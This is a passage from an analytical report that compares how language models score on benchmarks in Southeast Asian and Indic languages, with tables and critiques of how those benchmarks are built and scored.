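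The leading models' scores drop more in reading. Claude Sonnet 5 scores 6.8 points lower in the low tier than in English, a slightly larger drop than Gemini 3.7 Flash's. GPT-5.6 Luna scored low because it often paraphrased the passage, even in English, when the task was to copy from it. Han and colleagues report that Burmese, Khmer and Lao had the lowest reading scores in the low tier, all below 75. Gemini 3 Flash averages 79.5 over the tier's eight languages. If it also scored below 75 in those three, its average in the other five, which all use Latin letters, must be above 82, close to its 83.6 in the high tier.

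The models differ most clearly in translation, which is scored by estimated errors on a scale that ends at 25. From the high tier to the low tier, the scores for Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna rise from 2.4 to 3.5, while Gemma's doubles and Qwen2.5-7B's reaches 17.6. Ilocano is also hard for Gemma to translate, with a score of 9.2.

Google tested its own models on translations it had commissioned and scored one task with its own program. Claude Sonnet 5 comes close to Gemini on most tasks, so the overall findings don't depend on trusting Google's ranking of its own models. A bigger concern is that all the test material except the Indonesian science questions was originally written in English. Han and colleagues acknowledge that such a test may favour models trained on a lot of translated text.

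The small models in the comparison are also old. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B date from 2024, and their successors are better. *BURMESE-SAN* (Aung, Montalan and colleagues, 2026) reports results on a Burmese benchmark where guessing scores about 0. Qwen2.5-7B scored 8.0, and Qwen3-8B scored 26.3, or 37.1 when it reasoned before answering. Qwen2.5's 36.2% in low-tier mathematics is therefore a poor estimate of what a small model can do now, although 37.1 out of 100 in Burmese is still weak.

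### What the wrong answers look like

According to Han and colleagues, confusion between related languages, such as mixing up Ilocano *lawas* ("week") with Cebuano *lawas* ("body"), was not the main cause of errors. When this happens, the model probably picks the meaning from the language it has seen more often. Han and colleagues suspect the same thing happens between Thai and Lao or between Indonesian and Malay, but they did not measure it. A user would find such a mistake hard to spot because the model's reasoning is coherent and only the subject is wrong.

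For reading, the researchers counted how often a model's answer appeared word for word in the passage. Gemini 3 Pro did this reliably in all 12 languages, but the four other models did much worse in Burmese and Khmer. The researchers call this a "grounding collapse", meaning that the models stopped relying on the passage. That conclusion is too strong, because the mismatch between Western and local digits described earlier may account for some of the low scores. Converting all the digits to one form before scoring would show how much of the collapse remains.

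Word overlap is also awkward to measure in these languages. Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Thai don't normally put spaces between words, so a program has to decide where each word ends before it can count the shared ones. In *LaoBench*, Gao, Xuan and colleagues (2025) warn that this choice affects translation scores in Lao, and they used a Lao word splitter before computing their own.

Reading comprehension scores can also overstate how well a model understands a language. When a question begins with "when" and the passage contains one date, a model can copy the date without understanding much else. *LoraxBench* (Aji and Cohn, 2025) found signs of this in Indonesia's local languages. Given the passage, models did nearly as well in some local languages as in Indonesian. Without it, every model did worse on the same questions, and the gap between Indonesian and the local languages grew. Part of that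 growth reflects missing knowledge, since the model has to supply the fact itself, but the result is still a reason to be careful with a good reading score in a language such as Sundanese.

### Burmese

SEA-HELM, the test suite that Susanto and colleagues built for five languages, now also covers Malay and Burmese. It has included Tamil from the start because Tamil is an official language of Singapore. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (AI Singapore, 2026) describes the new version, which runs each model eight times and averages the results. Some tasks are now harder to answer correctly by guessing. In a test built around everyday situations in the Philippines, models must now write their own responses instead of choosing among suggested ones as before. In the grammar test, they must produce sentences that follow a given rule.

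The scores below are from 15 September 2026 and cover two general open-weight models from NVIDIA. SEA-HELM adjusts its scores for guessing, so 0 means no better than chance.

| Model | Indonesian | Malay | Filipino | Thai | Vietnamese | Tamil | Burmese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano (30 billion parameters) | 65.4 | 58.0 | 55.5 | 62.9 | 60.7 | 22.5 | 3.2 |
| Nemotron 3 Super (120 billion parameters) | 70.8 | 68.7 | 66.9 | 56.6 | 55.3 | 21.8 | 5.0 |

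SEA-HELM uses different datasets for different languages, so a difference of a few points between two languages means little, but the 66-point gap between Indonesian and Burmese is large enough to be meaningful. The larger model scored exactly 0 in Burmese on both culture and general knowledge. It was no better than the smaller one in Tamil, and worse in Thai and Vietnamese. A version that AI Singapore adapted to the region scored 31.4 in Burmese, less than half its score in Indonesian.

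Other models do far better. Aung and colleagues tested dozens of models on 3,920 Burmese items across seven tasks, including reading, translation, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. Native speakers checked the material throughout. The researchers retranslated several widely used tests, including the translation set FLORES+, because they found the existing Burmese versions poor, which casts some doubt on older Burmese scores from those tests. They also kept posts that mix Burmese and English, since people in Myanmar write that way on social media.

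Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 72.4 out of 100, followed by GPT-5 with 66.5. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o, from the previous generation, scored only 51.6. Meta's open-weight models improved even faster, from 23.1 for Llama 3.3 70B to 51.5 for Llama 4 Maverick. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the scores probably understate what the best current models can do.

Commercial models appear to lead open-weight ones by less than the almost 18 points that Aung and colleagues report, because their comparison leaves out open-weight models that reason before answering. One of those, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen 3, scored 66.4 in their own tests, level with GPT-5 and six points behind Gemini. Claude Opus 4.1's results also need caution, because it scored exactly zero on two of the seven tasks and high on others, which looks more like a fault in how its answers were read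 than an inability to understand Burmese.

The benchmark doesn't establish how well a model would serve an ordinary Burmese speaker. Aung and colleagues wrote all their instructions in formal Burmese, which can differ a lot from informal Burmese in vocabulary and structure. The native speakers who checked the items were mostly university students aged 18 to 25.

### Lao and local knowledge

For Lao, Gao and colleagues had experts write more than 17,000 items from Lao school textbooks, laws, encyclopedias and other local sources. They keep more than 10,000 of the questions private, so that developers cannot train on them. The published ones include school subjects and questions on the history, law, culture and environment of Laos. These are the averages over the subject areas in each group:

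| | School subjects | Knowledge of Laos |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning setting) | 89.7% | 74.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.6% | 73.7% |

The models probably do worse on the local questions mainly because they lack the facts, rather than because their Lao is poor, since the school questions are also in Lao. GPT-5 scored 99.5% on school-level questions about health and the environment, but 66.6% on questions about the history and development of Laos. Harder vocabulary may explain part of the difference, and separating the two causes cleanly would require an English version of the questions.

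The human scores come from experts, and many Lao adults would presumably score below 98% on questions about treaties and administrative law. The 24-point gap therefore measures how far GPT-5 was from an expert in late 2025, when Gao and colleagues ran most of their tests. A person deciding whether to use a model might care more about how it compares with the sources people have now.

Longer reasoning does not reliably make up for missing knowledge. Gao and colleagues report that it consistently improves results, especially on local knowledge, but their detailed scores are mixed. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 11 points on questions about nature and science in Laos but lost slightly on history, and Qwen3-Plus hardly changed. *SEA-NLI* (Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) covers eight countries and tests whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another when the answer depends on local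 culture. All 17 models did poorly, mainly because they lacked the cultural knowledge, and asking them to work step by step helped little.

### Indonesia's local languages

Most Southeast Asian languages are not national languages. Indonesia alone has about 700 languages, and Aji and Cohn tested models on Indonesian and 19 others, from Javanese to Ambonese Malay, which has about 200,000 speakers. They had professionals translate six kinds of task from Indonesian instead of English, so the questions concern things that people in Indonesia are likely to know, and the versions can be compared across languages.

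Models did worse in most local languages than in Indonesian, but the number of speakers did not predict how much worse. Banjar and Buginese each have about four million speakers, yet models handled Banjar well, while Buginese was among the hardest languages to translate. Banjar is closely related to Indonesian, and Buginese more distantly. Models also did well in Betawi, the speech of Jakarta, which resembles Indonesian and often appears in casual Indonesian posts. Training on a large language can help a model considerably in a small one with similar words.

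Some of the tasks were hard even in Indonesian. In one, the model is given a sentence and must use local common sense to pick the more likely cause or effect from two options. Most models scored near 50%, which is chance, while people score about 95%. The newest models in the study were Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 3, so these results are also more useful for comparing languages than for judging current systems.

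Aji and Cohn also tested polite and casual speech. In Javanese, "me" is *aku* among friends and *kula* to a parent, a boss or sometimes a stranger, and many other common words also change. Of the 3,621 different words in their formal Javanese text, only 2,130 appear in the casual version. Every model did better in casual Javanese on every task. People write the formal variety less often, so models have probably seen less of it. Sundanese and Madurese showed no such pattern. A single score for Javanese can therefore hide a weakness in the formal variety, which a clinic or government office would need.

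### Conversation

In 2024, Lovenia, Mahendra and colleagues published *SEACrowd*, a project that gathered datasets for nearly 1,000 Southeast Asian languages. They reported that the models of the time wrote text in several of the region's languages that resembled translations more than natural writing. The models have changed since then, and multiple-choice scores cannot show whether this problem has gone away, because they measure whether answers are correct, not whether writing sounds natural.

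*CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can help someone over several turns of conversation, using scenarios from ten places in East and Southeast Asia. In one, a Malaysian Chinese father is planning a morning tea ceremony at a hotel before his child's wedding, and mentions only later that he'll bring incense. The assistant has to notice that open flames may break the hotel's fire rules, while still respecting the ritual. An LLM plays the user and reveals the details gradually. An LLM judge with access to a hidden list of taboos and requirements scores the assistant from 1 to 5 on being helpful, honest and harmless.

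Each of 18 models went through the same 7,305 scenarios in English and in a local language. GPT-5 mini had the highest average score, 4.28, and GPT-5.4 scored 4.11. GPT-5.4 was better at avoiding the listed taboos and safety problems. It avoided all of them in 91.0% of conversations, while the average for all 18 models was 81.2%.

GPT-5 mini's first place deserves little weight, because the same model also simulated the user and judged the conversations. Tan and colleagues compared its scores with those of 42 human annotators and found that they were within one point of each other 90.1% of the time, slightly more often than the annotators' scores were within one point of one another. But the best and worst models are only about one point apart. The annotators also rated conversations in which the assistant had received the hidden requirements in advance, so their agreement with the judge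 doesn't show whether it favours its own style over a competitor's. Such favouritism is a real risk, since in Gao and colleagues' test of open-ended Lao answers, the judge Qwen3-Max gave Qwen models higher marks than the other judge did.

The comparison between languages is more useful, since the same judge scored each model in both. Gemini models scored 0.10 to 0.25 points higher in the local languages than in English, while DeepSeek V3.1 scored lower. The small Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.03 in English and 2.46 in the local languages. These averages include Chinese, Japanese and Korean, so the gap in Southeast Asian languages alone could be larger or smaller. The ten places also leave out Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, whose languages were the hardest for models in DEEPSEA's reading test.

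## How models perform in Indic languages

The broadest recent comparison for Indian languages comes from *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs*, the October 2026 paper whose benchmark audits appeared earlier. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat ran ten open-weight models on tests of mathematics, science, knowledge, programming, translation, instruction following and conversation. Five of the ten show how uneven a single model can be:

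| Model (developer) | Mathematics | Exam knowledge | Facts about India (English / Indic) | Instructions | Language quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Super (NVIDIA) | 97.2 | 90.1 | 73.9 / 66.4 | 61.1 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 97.8 | 87.6 | 65.4 / 61.8 | 85.0 | 4.9 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B (Meta) | 95.2 | 87.2 | 64.0 / 61.0 | 85.3 | 4.8 |
| Sarvam 105B (Sarvam) | 96.5 | 84.4 | 59.3 / 51.2 | 82.9 | 3.6 |
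| Qwen3 30B (Alibaba) | 92.2 | 78.7 | 44.1 / 34.2 | 66.7 | 3.5 |

The mathematics column gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH500, a translated set of English competition problems. The exam knowledge column uses MILU-1.5, the cleaned version of the Indian exam benchmark. The facts column uses IndicQuest v2, which Jain, Mahajan and colleagues wrote in English from Indian curricula and translated into 19 languages (*L3Cube-IndicQuest v2*, 2026). The instructions column uses the corrected IndicIFEval and counts a prompt only if the model followed every instruction in it. The language quality column gives a rating by another LLM, Gemini 3.8 Flash, apparently out of 5.

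These columns measure at least three abilities: solving translated problems, knowing facts about India, and writing prose that sounds natural to speakers. Nemotron 3.5 Super matches Gemma 4 31B in mathematics and scores well above it on facts about India, but far below it on language quality.

### Solving translated problems and following instructions

On MATH500, the strongest models' scores vary by about three points or less across twelve of the larger Indian languages. The translators had to keep numerals and notation unchanged, so much of each problem is the same in every language. Only the final answer counts, so a model that understands the question can also work in whichever language it handles best.

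The test is also too easy to show large differences between languages. The average score is 97%, but a three-point drop from that average would still double the number of errors.

Instruction following varies more across languages. For the leading Gemma and Muse models and Nemotron 3.5 Super, the gap between the best and worst Indian language is about 8.5 to 11.6 points. Many of the instructions concern the wording or length of the text, so a model can't meet them by reasoning in English and translating a number at the end.

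A single average per language hides how much the gap between languages varies by task. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model scores 97 in mathematics and 89 in instruction following in Hindi, and 95 and 78 in Odia. The averages are 93 and 86.5, a gap of 6.5 points. That overstates the 2-point gap that matters to a mathematics tutor and understates the 11-point gap that matters to an office that needs letters in a fixed format. Adding two more mathematics tests with the same scores would shrink the average gap to about 4 points without any change in the model.

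Jayakumar and colleagues provide a direct comparison with English in their original IndicIFEval study, published in February 2026. These are the percentages of prompts on which models followed every instruction, using the 321 prompts shared by all languages:

| Model | English | Hindi | Average of 14 Indic languages | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3 | 91.0 | 90.0 | 86.0 (Odia) |
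| GPT-5 | 95.0 | 92.8 | 88.9 | 80.4 (Sanskrit) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.2 | 85.0 | 76.1 | 64.8 (Sanskrit) |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.2 | 78.5 | 72.8 | 64.8 (Sanskrit) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.6 | 79.4 | 72.0 | 63.5 (Odia) |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 77.3 | 70.4 | 38.8 | 26.5 (Telugu) |

Averaged over all the sizes tested, the gap between English and the Indic languages was about 21 points for Google's Gemma 3, 27 for Alibaba's Qwen3, 32 for Meta's Llama and 42 for Cohere's Aya Expanse. Model size mattered as much as family. Gemma's gap fell from 39 points for the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, to 12 for the largest, with 27 billion. Letting Qwen3 models reason before answering raised scores by roughly 5 to 8 points in all but the smallest model.

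These scores predate the corrections to the checking programs, so the true gaps could be larger or smaller. A three-point gap might disappear, but a 30-point gap is unlikely to.

When prompts asked for a reply in English with particular capitalisation, models scored 28 points lower if the prompt was in Hindi than if it was in English. For other kinds of instruction, the drop in Hindi was 11 to 16 points. Some models replied in Hindi, while others replied in English but ignored the capitalisation. A clerk who asks in Hindi for an English letter could have the same problem, even with a model that does well in either language alone.

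### Knowing facts about India

When *MILU* (2024) introduced the exam benchmark, GPT-4o scored highest, at 72%. In the October 2026 comparison, Nemotron 3.5 Super reached 90.1% on the cleaned version. Cleaning raised scores by only about 1.5 points, so most of the gain comes from better models.

All ten models did better on MILU-1.5 in English than on average in the Indic languages. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat report that the gap is much smaller for the strongest models, but they don't give scores by language. They also treat the English and Indic scores as directly comparable. They may not be, because the benchmark draws on regional and state exams, so the questions probably differ between languages. Harder questions in the Indic languages would lower all ten models' scores, so the consistent gap doesn't by itself show that the models are worse in those languages.

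IndicQuest v2 avoids this problem because it is a parallel benchmark. All ten models again scored higher in English. Gemma 4 31B lost less than 4 points in the Indic languages, but it scored only 65.4 in English. If the scale runs to 100, most of what it got wrong was information it couldn't supply in English either. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a smaller NVIDIA model, fell from 52.9 to 28.2, so language was a large part of its difficulty.

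Broad tests of general knowledge no longer separate the best models well, at least in Hindi. On Artificial Analysis' *Hindi Language* page, the top five models, all from 2025 and early 2026, score 91 to 94 points. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a benchmark meant to be harder, with 2,278 questions about Indian culture and everyday life, from food and sport to law and religion. OpenAI worked with 261 Indian experts to collect the questions, which are written in ten Indian languages, English, and Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English.

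Each IndQA question has its own list of things that a good answer should include or avoid, with points for each. An LLM checks the answer against the list, and the score is the share of possible points earned. Adda247, an Indian exam-preparation site, reports initial scores of 34.9% for GPT-5, 34.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 20.3% for GPT-4o.

OpenAI kept only questions that most of its own strongest models had failed, and it used GPT-5 for part of that selection. This makes every score low, so GPT-5's 35% doesn't mean that it fails two-thirds of ordinary questions about India. The selection may also put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, so GPT-5's 0.6-point lead over Gemini is weak evidence of which model is better. OpenAI warns against comparing scores across languages, since each language has different questions. The benchmark is most useful for following one company's models over time.

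### IndicParam and the smaller languages

Most of these tests cover only the larger languages. *INDICPARAM* (Maheshwari, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) has 13,207 questions in 11 languages with less text: Nepali, Gujarati, Marathi, Odia, Dogri, Maithili, Rajasthani, Sanskrit, Bodo, Santali and Konkani. The questions come from UGC-NET papers set between 2012 and 2018. UGC-NET is the national exam that determines who may teach at Indian universities or enter a PhD programme.

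The best of 20 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 58%. GPT-5 followed with 45%, DeepSeek V3.2 with 43.1% and Claude Haiku 4.5 with 42.7%. Each question has four options, so guessing gives about 25%. If $a$ is a model's accuracy, this formula sets guessing to 0 and a perfect score to 1:

$$s = \frac{a - 0.25}{0.75}$$

GPT-5's 45% becomes 27%, and Gemini's 58% becomes 44%.

The paper gives two accounts of how the models answered. Its prompt tells the model to reply with only one letter, but its discussion of limitations describes comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the options. Neither method lets a model write out its reasoning. That would be a serious handicap in mathematics but probably matters less here, because many questions require a fact that the model either has learned or hasn't.

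The questions are also narrow in content, since all of them come from language papers on literature and linguistics. One Marathi question asks which of four plays the dramatist Vijay Tendulkar did not write, which many educated Marathi speakers might not know. The study includes no human scores, so a score of 45% can't show how a model compares with a native speaker, let alone whether it can explain a prescription in Marathi.

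Maheshwari and colleagues separated questions about language from questions about other facts. In Maithili, Gemini got 85.4% of the language questions right but only 50.4% of the others. In Odia, it scored 78.6% on language and 60.9% on other facts. This suggests that in these two languages, missing literary knowledge lowered its scores more than an inability to read the questions. Sanskrit shows the opposite pattern, with 64.4% on language and 74.4% on other facts. However, the language questions are a poor test of fluency. One in Dogri asks for the smallest unit of language, which a model could have learned from an English linguistics textbook. The official answer is "sound", although many linguists would prefer "phoneme", which was also an option.

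These results are also a year old, and several of the commercial models were the faster, cheaper versions in their families, so current leading models may do considerably better. This is hard to check because no Indic benchmark has become standard among India's major developers, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). On its *Multilingual support* page, Anthropic reports its current models' scores on Global MMLU, a translated test, and advises customers to test any other languages they need.

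### Writing natural prose

Gnani Evon, a 30-billion-parameter model in the October comparison, scored 4.33 for correctness but only 1.65 for language quality on translated everyday requests from the AlpacaEval benchmark. Gemma 4 31B scored 4.89 and 4.92. In a separate set of conversations, the judge also rated whether models used the right language and script, and Gnani Evon scored 25.0 to Gemma's 75.8. Gnani Evon's low language-quality score may therefore be partly due to replies in English or in the wrong script, as well as clumsy sentences.

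The judge is a Google model, and it gave two Google models the highest marks for language, so it may favour a familiar style. But it rated Meta's Muse Glimmer almost as highly. NVIDIA co-wrote the paper, yet its own Nemotron received low marks, so bias towards the publisher's own model is unlikely to explain the scores.

Translation scores point the same way without relying on an LLM judge. The measure chrF++ compares a translation with a human one by counting shared words and sequences of letters, from 0 to 100. When translating from Indic languages into English, Nemotron 3.5 Super scored 63.4 and Gemma 4 31B scored 64.6 on a set of general texts. In the other direction, they scored 43.0 and 49.7. Nemotron therefore seems to understand Indic text nearly as well as Gemma but to write it less well. (The two directions can't be compared with each other, because chrF++ scores depend on the language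 of the output.)

Measuring overlap with a reference translation also has a weakness, because it penalises good sentences that use different words. A high score on either measure is a reason to shortlist a model and have native speakers read its output.

### Hindi, other large languages and small ones

Hindi usually has the smallest gap with English, especially in weaker models. Across the 22 models that Jayakumar and colleagues tested, the average score was 82.1% in English, 65.4% in Hindi, 60.3% in Urdu, 59.5% in Bengali, 49.2% in Odia and 47.1% in Sanskrit. Among the strongest models, Hindi's advantage over other widely spoken Indic languages mostly disappears. Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.0% in Hindi, 92.5% in Bengali and 93.2% in Punjabi, with a difference of about seven prompts between Hindi and Punjabi.

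Hindi's lead also depends on the task. *HinTel-AlignBench* (Chigrupaatii, Kanishka and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions about images, and scores were lower than in English by an average of 8.3 points in Hindi and 5.5 in Telugu. On the questions shared by both languages, the two were within a point of each other. For GPT-4.1 alone, the drop was 3.8 points in Hindi and 8.6 in Telugu.

For the smallest scheduled languages, translation provides some of the clearest evidence. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat compared general models with IndicTrans2, a translation system built for India's scheduled languages. These are chrF++ scores for translating from English:

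| Translator | Hindi | Tamil | Odia | Maithili | Konkani | Santali | Bodo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndicTrans2 | 58.1 | 56.5 | 47.5 | 49.4 | 41.7 | 27.8 | 44.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 55.9 | 51.6 | 45.1 | 43.8 | 31.1 | 23.0 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 52.1 | 46.3 | 34.6 | 32.0 | 29.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Scores are best compared within each column. Gemma is about 2 points behind IndicTrans2, the specialist system, in Hindi and 26 behind in Bodo. IndicTrans2 reaches 44.0 in Bodo, so the test itself can't explain Gemma's low score. Qwen3.6 translates Hindi reasonably well but produces almost nothing that matches the reference translations in Santali or Bodo.

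Gemma's scores in the smallest languages also depend heavily on the output format. The table shows its scores when the researchers asked for the translation in JSON, a structured format that programs can read. When they asked for plain text at the same setting, Gemma repeated itself, and its score dropped to 1.0 in Bodo and 7.8 in Santali. Its Hindi score rose slightly, to 56.9, so a developer who tested only in Hindi would miss the failure.

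In IndicParam, Bodo is again among the hardest languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 48.1%, but GPT-5 scored 31.6% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.1%, close to guessing. Scores in the other small languages don't follow a simple order. GPT-5 scored higher in Dogri (45.7%) than in Gujarati (40.0%), although FineWeb2 has about 1,500 times as much Gujarati text. These scores don't show that GPT-5 knows Dogri better, because the exams differ between languages in subject and form. Ordinary multiple choice makes up 98% of the Maithili questions but 22% of the Dogri ones, which more often involve matching lists or putting items in order.

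Averages can also hide weaker results in the smallest languages. GPT-5 averaged 45.1% on the eight sets that Maheshwari and colleagues class as extremely low-resource, about the same as in the four larger languages. But it did unusually well on two of those sets, Sanskrit and a mixture of Sanskrit and English, and without them its average falls to 40.8%.

IndicParam lists Santali under its own script, Ol Chiki, but the Santali sample questions in the paper are in Devanagari. If the rest are too, the benchmark does not test whether a model can read Santali in Ol Chiki.

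Several languages lack even this much evidence. IndicIFEval covers 14 of the 22 scheduled languages and leaves out Bodo, Dogri, Kashmiri, Konkani, Maithili, Manipuri, Santali and Sindhi. IndicParam covers five of these, but not Kashmiri, Manipuri or Sindhi. The translation comparison leaves out Dogri, Kashmiri and Sindhi, and its Manipuri scores cannot be used to compare systems because the reference translations use the Bengali script while the specialist systems produce Meetei script. *Inspect India Evals* (2026), from India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, includes general-knowledge questions in 16 Indian languages, but its published results cover only five open-weight models.

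Developers also concentrate their work on the languages that already have the most tests. Anthropic describes an effort to improve its training data in ten of India's most widely spoken languages, including Hindi and Malayalam, and says it is developing tests for agriculture and law with Indian organisations. A health service that needs Dogri or Kashmiri can't assume that improvements in those ten languages will extend to either one. It would have to write its own test questions and have speakers judge the answers.

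## How to test code-switched and Romanised input

Most of the tests described so far use one language at a time, in its standard script, but many users mix languages or type in Latin letters. These are separate difficulties, and a test that introduces both at once can't show which one caused an error.

### The grammar of a mixed sentence

Speakers don't switch at random. In the usual account, one language, the *matrix language*, supplies the frame of the sentence, meaning its word order, endings and small grammatical words. The other, the *embedded language*, supplies words that fit into the frame. *Indi-RomCoM*, the benchmark of Romanised mixed instructions, gives this example:

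> Yeh loan ke liye mujhe kya karna padega?

It means "What do I have to do to get this loan?" Hindi is the matrix language, so *ke liye* ("for") comes after *loan* and the verb comes last. The only English word is *loan*.

*Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* (Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues, 2026) describes two rules that linguists have proposed for where speakers can switch languages. Under the *equivalence constraint*, people switch only where the word orders of the two languages match. Under the *free morpheme constraint*, they don't switch between the root of a word and its ending.

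Ordinary messages seem to break both rules. In the Hindi example, the word orders don't match around "loan", because English puts "for" before the noun and Hindi puts its equivalent after. In Tamil, someone can write *antha song ah* ("that song"), where the Tamil ending *ah* marks the English word *song* as the object. A linguist can keep the rules by treating *loan* and *song* as borrowed words, but then the rules depend on the unclear distinction between borrowing and switching. This matters for testing because researchers often have an LLM write mixed text that follows these rules, and real users may not follow them.

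### Spelling in Latin letters

Hindi has no standard spelling in Latin letters. *Challenges and Limitations with the Metrics Measuring the Complexity of Code-Mixed Text* (Srivastava and Singh, 2021) includes posts from ten Hindi–English datasets in which *nahi* ("not") also appears as *nhi*, *nai*, *nae* and *ni*. A model that recognises *nahi* but not *ni* will interpret the sentence as its opposite. Some Romanised Hindi words are also spelled like English ones, such as *the*, which means "were" in Hindi.

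Malay, Indonesian and Filipino already use Latin letters, so mixing them with English involves no change of script.

### Measuring how mixed a text is

The most common measure is the *Code-Mixing Index*:

$$\text{CMI} = 100\left(1 - \frac{\max_i w_i}{n - u}\right)$$

Here $w_i$ is the number of words in language $i$, $n$ is the total number of words, and $u$ is the number that belong to no particular language, such as names and hashtags. The loan question has seven Hindi words and one English word, so its index is 100 × (1 − 7/8) = 12.5. An unmixed text scores 0, and a text in two languages scores at most 50, because the dominant language supplies at least half the words.

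This formula ignores how often the writer switches. Gambäck and Das (2016), in *Comparing the Level of Code-Switching in Corpora*, added the number of switch points in a revised version, and other researchers have since changed the index in their own ways. One variant comes from *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, the January 2026 study behind a benchmark called CodeMixQA. These are the results for the loan question, all on a scale of 100:

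| Definition | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard index | 1 − 7/8 | 12.5 |
| CodeMixQA: words outside the dominant language plus switch points, divided by all words | (1 + 2)/8 | 37.5 |
| *Indi-RomCoM*: share of the English version's words replaced by Hindi | 9/10 | 90 |

Two papers can report the same index for very different texts. One dataset that Srivastava and Singh examined has a reported index of 75.76, which the standard formula cannot produce for two languages.

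The index also ignores word order. *Father ab hospital mein hi rahenge* ("Father will stay in the hospital now") gets the same score when its words are shuffled to mean that the hospital will stay in Father. The score also depends on software that labels each word's language, and Srivastava and Singh found that five such programs disagreed. Human raters can disagree too. Three bilingual raters scored the mixing in one post as 0, 1 and 9 out of 10, while the index scored it 0. The index is good enough for roughly describing a test set, but not for deciding which messages belong in it.

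### Romanised instructions in four Indian languages

*Indi-RomCoM*, published in June 2026, used 100 English items for each of seven tasks: word analogies, breaking a question into steps, school arithmetic, paraphrase, sentiment, inference between two sentences, and toxicity detection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced some of the English words with Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati or Tamil ones, and software converted the result to Latin letters. Four languages and three levels of mixing gave 8,400 items in total. The table shows average accuracy over all tasks and languages, and the share of replies to mixed items that were mostly in English.

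| Model | English | Light mixing | Medium | Heavy | Replies mostly in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.7 | 63.4 | 61.9 | 61.2 | 35.9 |
| Sarvam-30B | 64.2 | 59.8 | 57.3 | 56.1 | 26.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61.4 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 54.1 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.6 | 51.5 | 50.6 | 50.5 | 97.5 |
| Mistral-3B | 37.2 | 24.8 | 22.1 | 19.7 | 86.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.5 | 34.7 | 34.0 | 33.8 | 92.0 |

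Claude's score fell 7.5 points from English to heavily mixed input. Sarvam-30B's fell 8.1, so its training on Indian languages didn't make it more robust than Claude. Mistral-3B's score fell by almost half. Qwen3-14B scored higher on mixed items than on English ones, but its English score is so low that it may have had trouble with the format of the English test.

The published tables contain at least one serious error. Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-9B have identical numbers in every column, which three different models would not produce. Their rows are unusable, and small differences between the other models deserve little weight.

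It is also unclear how much of the drop comes from mixing. Claude lost 7.5 points, 5.3 of them at the lightest level of mixing, where the text is closest to English. The paper calls its levels 25%, 50% and 75%, but the average share of English words replaced was 25%, 29% and 36%, and in arithmetic only 8%, 10% and 15%. At every level, the task instructions were also mixed and the model had to answer in the mixed language, so some of the errors may come from reading the instructions or writing the answer.

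The conversion to Latin letters may have caused other problems. One printed Tamil example contains *jharibharghghaghghudhiya*, apparently the word for "verifiable", which a Tamil speaker would more likely type as something like *sariparkkakkudiya*. The benchmark has no native-script condition, so readers can't use its scores to separate the effect of spelling from that of mixing languages.

Every prompt asked the model to answer in the language and script of the input. In pilot runs without that instruction, all the models answered in English. With it, Claude still replied mostly in English to 31% of lightly mixed items and 41% of heavily mixed ones.

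The measure behind these figures is crude. It counts a reply as English if more than 70% of its words are English, but a lightly mixed item is itself about three-quarters English, so a reply with the same mix would fail. This doesn't explain why Claude's rate rose as the mixing got heavier. A low rate can also hide failures, because a reply in Devanagari counts as "not English" although the prompt asked for Latin letters.

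Most models got fewer than half of the toxicity items right. The paper treats this as a failure to detect harm in mixed language, but according to its appendix, the researchers mixed languages only in the label and explanation, not in the toxic text. Half the items were toxic and half were harmless, so random guessing would get about half right. Scores below that suggest that models gave labels the scorer didn't accept. Testing whether models miss abuse in mixed language requires examples that people wrote that way.

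Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised Claude's score on heavily mixed items from 61.2% to 67.6%. It also raised the English score from 68.7% to 74.6%, so the gap only narrowed from 7.5 points to 7.0. Sarvam's gap went from 8.1 points to 7.9. Examples are still worth adding because users benefit from the higher score even if the gap remains.

### When mixing helps

All these comparisons start from English. The result can reverse when the comparison starts from the other language, as Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Lost in the Mix*. They used tests of reading, general knowledge and inference, and had an LLM replace nouns in both directions: foreign nouns in English text, and English nouns in Arabic, German, French and Chinese text. These are the accuracies for Arabic, in percent:

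| Model | English | English with Arabic nouns | Arabic | Arabic with English nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57 | 47 | 35 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 48 | 38 | 44 |
| ALLaM 7B | 58 | 55 | 51 | 52 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 66 | 61 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69 | 65 | 63 | 66 |

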